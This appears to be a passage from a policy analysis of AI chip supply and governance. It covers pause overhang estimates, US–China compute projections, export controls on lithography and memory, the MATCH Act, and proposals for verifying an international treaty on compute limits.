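Opponents of a pause worry about an overhang, in which researchers keep inventing methods during a halt but lack the compute to use them fully. When chips become available again, developers apply all these methods at once, and AI advances faster than society can adjust. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe make this more plausible, because an idea may look unimpressive until someone tries it on a much larger cluster.

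Suppose that, in the scenario above, TSMC stops only for 2027 and 2028 and Nvidia then makes 100 million H100e a year, while efficiency triples every year. In 2029 the world's stock grows from 40 million to 144 million H100e. Compute multiplied by efficiency grows almost 11-fold that year, compared with less than fivefold if there had been no halt, so progress in 2029 is about one and a half times as fast.

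But AI doesn't get ahead of where it would have been without the halt. The stock of chips reaches 188 million in about May 2030 instead of at the end of 2028, a delay of nearly a year and a half. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that TSMC and the memory makers kept expanding while they had no AI chips to make. If they restarted at the 2026 level of 23 million chips a year, the delay would be longer than the halt itself.

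If efficiency research is limited by the compute available for experiments, fewer ideas accumulate during a halt, and the jump when it ends is smaller. The overhang worry is therefore strongest when researchers can make rapid progress without more compute, which is also when a halt delays AI least. Whether the jump would be dangerous also depends on what governments and laboratories did with the extra time.

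### Who gains if one side slows

A ban on sales to China widens the American lead in compute, but a halt in production at TSMC would narrow it, because the United States would lose far more new compute than China.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that denying China chips and chipmaking machines for a few years would give democracies a buffer, letting them develop AI more slowly and carefully while staying ahead. He writes that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in large numbers, and he expects the decisive years for AI to come before it catches up. His company, Anthropic, would benefit commercially from the policy because it competes with Chinese developers. But Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei support his claim about chip supply, at least until 2028.

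Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any lead lasts long enough to be worth protecting. He notes that the benchmark gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a country gains almost nothing by giving up safety rules for speed. His 2025 figures probably exaggerate how close the two sides were, because scores bunch together when many models do well on the same test. A lead of about seven months is still short enough to support his main point, since a country can't use it for a two-year pause unless its rival slows down too.

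In the stock-and-flow scenario, the United States would still have a large lead over China in hardware at the end of 2028, despite the halt. If the chips of 2026 are distributed among countries as earlier ones were, the United States will have about 27 million of the 38 million H100e at the end of that year, and China about 4 million. Huawei's output would bring China to 6 million by the end of 2028. The United States would have more than four times as much, but far less than the roughly 130 million it would have had without the halt.

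In the optimistic forecast, China would have about 25 million H100e by the end of 2030, nearly as many as the United States, and it could be ahead if many older American chips had failed. With the lower estimate of its memory capacity, China would have about 20 million. An American government could therefore stop TSMC's AI production for two years and keep a large advantage in compute, but by 2030 it would need China to limit its own factories too.

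## Limits placed further up the supply chain

Without Beijing's consent, other governments can limit China's chip factories only by restricting what they import, mainly lithography machines, other chipmaking tools and memory. These limits work more slowly than a ban on finished chips, because a factory that can't buy new machines keeps using its old ones. But the most complex machines take far longer to replace than chips do.

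### What each limit would do to China

The table covers only limits on China. The lithography dates come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), which bases them on how long ASML took to develop its machines. The other times are rough judgements.

| What China can't buy | Main suppliers | Substitute | Time needed | Effect on other products |
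|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Chinese EUV machines | Until the late 2030s | Slower Chinese phone processors |
| New immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Chinese DUV machines | Until the mid-2030s | Fewer new chips for cars and appliances, less ordinary memory |
| Servicing of those machines | ASML | Chinese technicians and parts | Unknown, probably years | Lower output of many kinds of chips |
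| Etching, deposition and measuring tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Chinese tools | None for some steps, years for others | Same as for DUV machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | Two to four years for large volumes | Very little |
| Foundry output | TSMC, Samsung | SMIC | Years, and with slower chips | Small if the rule exempts phone processors |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei, smuggling | Partial at once | Very little |

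Immersion DUV machines print finer lines by placing water between the lens and the wafer. China depends on ASML's immersion machines to make all its advanced AI processors and all its HBM, according to congressional testimony from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank. Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, another think tank, estimate that Chinese-owned factories had imported 343 immersion DUV machines by early 2026, as Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports. About 270 were the NXT:1980i model, and China bought roughly 179 of those in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but says nobody can derive the yearly numbers from ASML's accounts.

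Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i lithography machine could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year. At that rate, 15 machines would be enough for all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China uses most of its machines for other products, but it could reassign some. Its supply of memory is a much tighter limit, so a ban on new lithography machines would probably change Huawei's output very little before about 2030.

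After that, the ban could matter a great deal. Brown says in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China's existing lithography machines could make only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if they made nothing else. If China kept importing about 90 machines a year, it might come close to American output within ten years. Both estimates assume that China solves its problems with other tools, so they show what lithography would allow rather than what Huawei is likely to make.

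Ending ASML's servicing would affect production sooner. Experts expect China would struggle to keep its ASML machines running, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. But @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who says he has worked in lithography for 30 years, warns in *Lithography War* that ending servicing could also help China develop its own machines. He argues that the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna would take over servicing about 350 machines, and could then dismantle them and collect operating data that even the factories running them can't see today.

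However, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) say in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that taking a machine apart reveals its components but not the experience needed to make them work together. They were writing about a single EUV machine, but a company that maintained hundreds of working DUV machines would gain some of that experience. A servicing ban might therefore lower China's output for a few years but end its need for ASML sooner.

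Limits on etching and deposition tools will lose their effect first. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites the broker Bernstein's estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. These suppliers have barely started in lithography. They plan to build only about 20 immersion machines in 2027 and still need important parts from Japan, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

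Tool limits also affect far more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it can't expand that production without more DUV machines. Rules for foundries can target AI chips more narrowly. Since January 2025, the United States has told foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless, for instance, an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Phone processors usually have fewer than that.

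Limiting new EUV machines worldwide would be a poor way to slow AI everywhere. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. If AI companies outbid phone makers until they had half, they could quadruple their wafer supply without any new machines, and phone buyers would bear much of the cost. A limit on HBM would take effect sooner and would also free memory factories to make more ordinary memory for phones and computers.

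### How allied suppliers can undercut a US rule

Suppose the United States bars Applied Materials from selling an etching machine to a SMIC factory. If Tokyo Electron makes an equally good one and Japan permits the sale, SMIC loses little more than the time it takes to install a different machine. The replacement rate for that tool is close to 100%, and Applied Materials loses revenue it could have spent on research.

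The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that each of the large toolmakers it studied had more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. Sales to those companies by five American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers rose from $9.5 billion to $26.2 billion, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by amuse on X. The article opposes the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, but says these numbers justify tougher action where allies undercut American rules. The totals include sales by American firms, so allies replacing those firms can explain only part of the increase.

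The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. It began requiring licences for the better immersion machines in September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i a year later, but it still approves many NXT:1980i sales. A machine approved for making 28-nanometre chips can later be moved to a 7-nanometre line. *The Lithography Loophole*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, therefore proposes that the rules cover all of China and depend on a machine's capabilities rather than its buyer. Washington has not substantially updated its own controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

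Congress may soon change that. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither house had yet voted on the final package.

- The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools. It tells US officials to negotiate matching rules with allies and, if that fails, to restrict the allies' companies directly.
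- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the inventory.

Washington would restrict foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over products made abroad with American technology. ASML is exposed to the rule partly because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California. If a company disobeyed, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut off its access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk. An early version of the MATCH Act would have stopped ASML from servicing machines in restricted Chinese factories. The latest version would require ASML to get US permission, so the effect would depend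 on how often officials refused.

The delay before the rules apply could weaken them by giving Chinese factories time to stockpile equipment. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Senate's version gives allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension. The House version gives them 240 days. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, Chinese factories could import about 60 more immersion machines in 240 days, although they have been buying fewer in 2026. Chinese companies similarly stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 controls took full effect.

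The Dutch government and the European Commission want Congress to drop the bill. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) adds that China has adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in China for complying with US restrictions.

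Opponents also say the bill would restrict the president's options. The amuse on X article gives a hypothetical example in which the Dutch offer to immediately stop servicing the best machines at several advanced factories in return for permission to keep supplying older machines. This deal might slow Huawei sooner than a broader ban in late 2027, but the president could accept it only if it met the bill's standard. However, the Dutch have less reason to make any offer if they expect Washington to do nothing.

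### Proposals for an international limit

An agreement that included China could limit AI chips without depending on export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several proposals, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would build limits into the chips.

One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, less than a thirtieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of connected AI chips would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to its declared location, though the draft sets no quota on chip production. In other work, members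 of the team have discussed shutting down chip factories altogether and checking compliance through the factories' electricity use.

Counting chips could begin with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), both at MIRI, propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that owners declare their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and cameras show whether any leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while developers can spread a training run over many small sites. Most existing chips would be fairly easy to find because a few American companies own them, but chips smuggled into China would be much harder to find.

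Inspectors could look for undeclared new chips by comparing records from different suppliers. Suppose memory makers report delivering 8 million HBM stacks for Nvidia's B300, which uses eight stacks per chip, while packaging companies report 900,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 7.2 million stacks. Unless inspectors find the other 800,000 in storage or among defective parts, someone may have used them to make 100,000 undeclared chips.

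EUV machines provide another check. According to News.at's *Hat China die wichtigste Maschine der Welt ergattert?*, ASML says it knows where all 340 it has made are, including 26 that have been retired. But in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. Under an agreement, inspectors would need to see the machines themselves.

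China's own production would be harder to monitor. Its factories use the same DUV machines for car chips and AI chips, so knowing where a machine is doesn't show which kind it is making. Inspectors would have to examine wafers at SMIC and Huawei, or watch the later steps, where CXMT stacks memory and packaging companies join it to processors. Beijing would have to admit the inspectors, and would surely demand equal access to TSMC, Samsung and American data centres.

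More advanced methods, such as chips that count their own operations or report their location, could reduce the need for visits. But Ansari rates the mechanisms a treaty needs most as the least mature. He cites estimates that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that installing enough of them would take another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, such a system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

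### A country outside the agreement, or a hidden factory

Critics object that a country outside the agreement, or a secret factory in a member country, would supply the missing chips. How serious this problem would be depends on what the agreement limits. The table compares four quantities of hidden compute with the nearly 100 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. It also shows how long each would take to train a model at MIRI's limit and one using 5 × 10^26 operations, about the amount Epoch AI has estimated for xAI's Grok 4. The times assume the chips run at 40% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed.

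| Hidden compute | Share of Nvidia's 2028 output | Run of 10^24 operations | Run of 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Almost none | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1% of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 0.007% | 4 days | 6 years |
| One year's output of 910Cs from one diverted DUV machine | 0.08% | 9 hours | 6 months |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 0.9% | 47 minutes | 16 days |

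None of these would noticeably offset a worldwide cut in chip production. But a limit on training runs is much easier to break, and even a small number of smuggled chips would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit. A violator who wanted to match Grok 4 within a year would need tens of thousands of chips. Better algorithms would lower that number over time. If efficiency tripled every year, 5,000 chips could do two years from now what takes 45,000 today.

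A hidden factory could therefore matter, but it would be difficult to build and supply. It would need many other tools besides a DUV machine, and 100,000 Ascend 910Cs use 800,000 stacks of HBM. Those chips would draw about 140 megawatts in CloudMatrix systems. Inspectors could look for the heat of a data centre that size from the air or space, although its owner could divide the chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart also recommend rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, since a project on this scale would need many workers.

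Small countries outside the agreement would pose little danger if its members refused to sell them chips and machines. China would pose more danger, because Huawei's expected output in 2026 exceeds the total compute xAI owned at the end of 2025. If China stayed out, it couldn't replace what the rest of the world gave up, but it could supply at least one leading developer and perhaps take the lead. An agreement without China might slow AI worldwide for several years, but the United States probably wouldn't stay in it for long.

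### How the two goals conflict

Export controls make it less risky for the United States to slow down, because a country far behind in hardware needs longer to catch up. They also make an agreement easier to check. Scher and Thiergart point out that controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to cooperate.

But the same controls give Beijing a reason to build a supply chain that other governments can neither cut off nor inspect. Brown notes that Washington can cut off rented chips at any time and refuse to export new ones, but has very little influence over chips China makes with its own tools. If China no longer needed ASML, other governments would lose a source of information about its factories and something to offer in return for inspections.

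American controls are only part of Beijing's reason for developing its own chipmaking equipment. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that China made lithography a national priority before the controls began. China's newest state chip fund has prioritized chipmaking equipment since the controls tightened. Lifting them would therefore probably slow China's work on its own machines but not stop it, while letting Huawei's suppliers buy better ones from abroad.

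Controls on lithography machines seem less likely to defeat their own purpose than controls on chips, because China needs much longer to replace the machines. They could also help bring about an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for inspections. The MATCH Act might complicate that offer, since the president couldn't easily lift restrictions that Congress had required. If Low and colleagues are right about Chinese DUV machines, the offer will lose much of its value by the mid-2030s.
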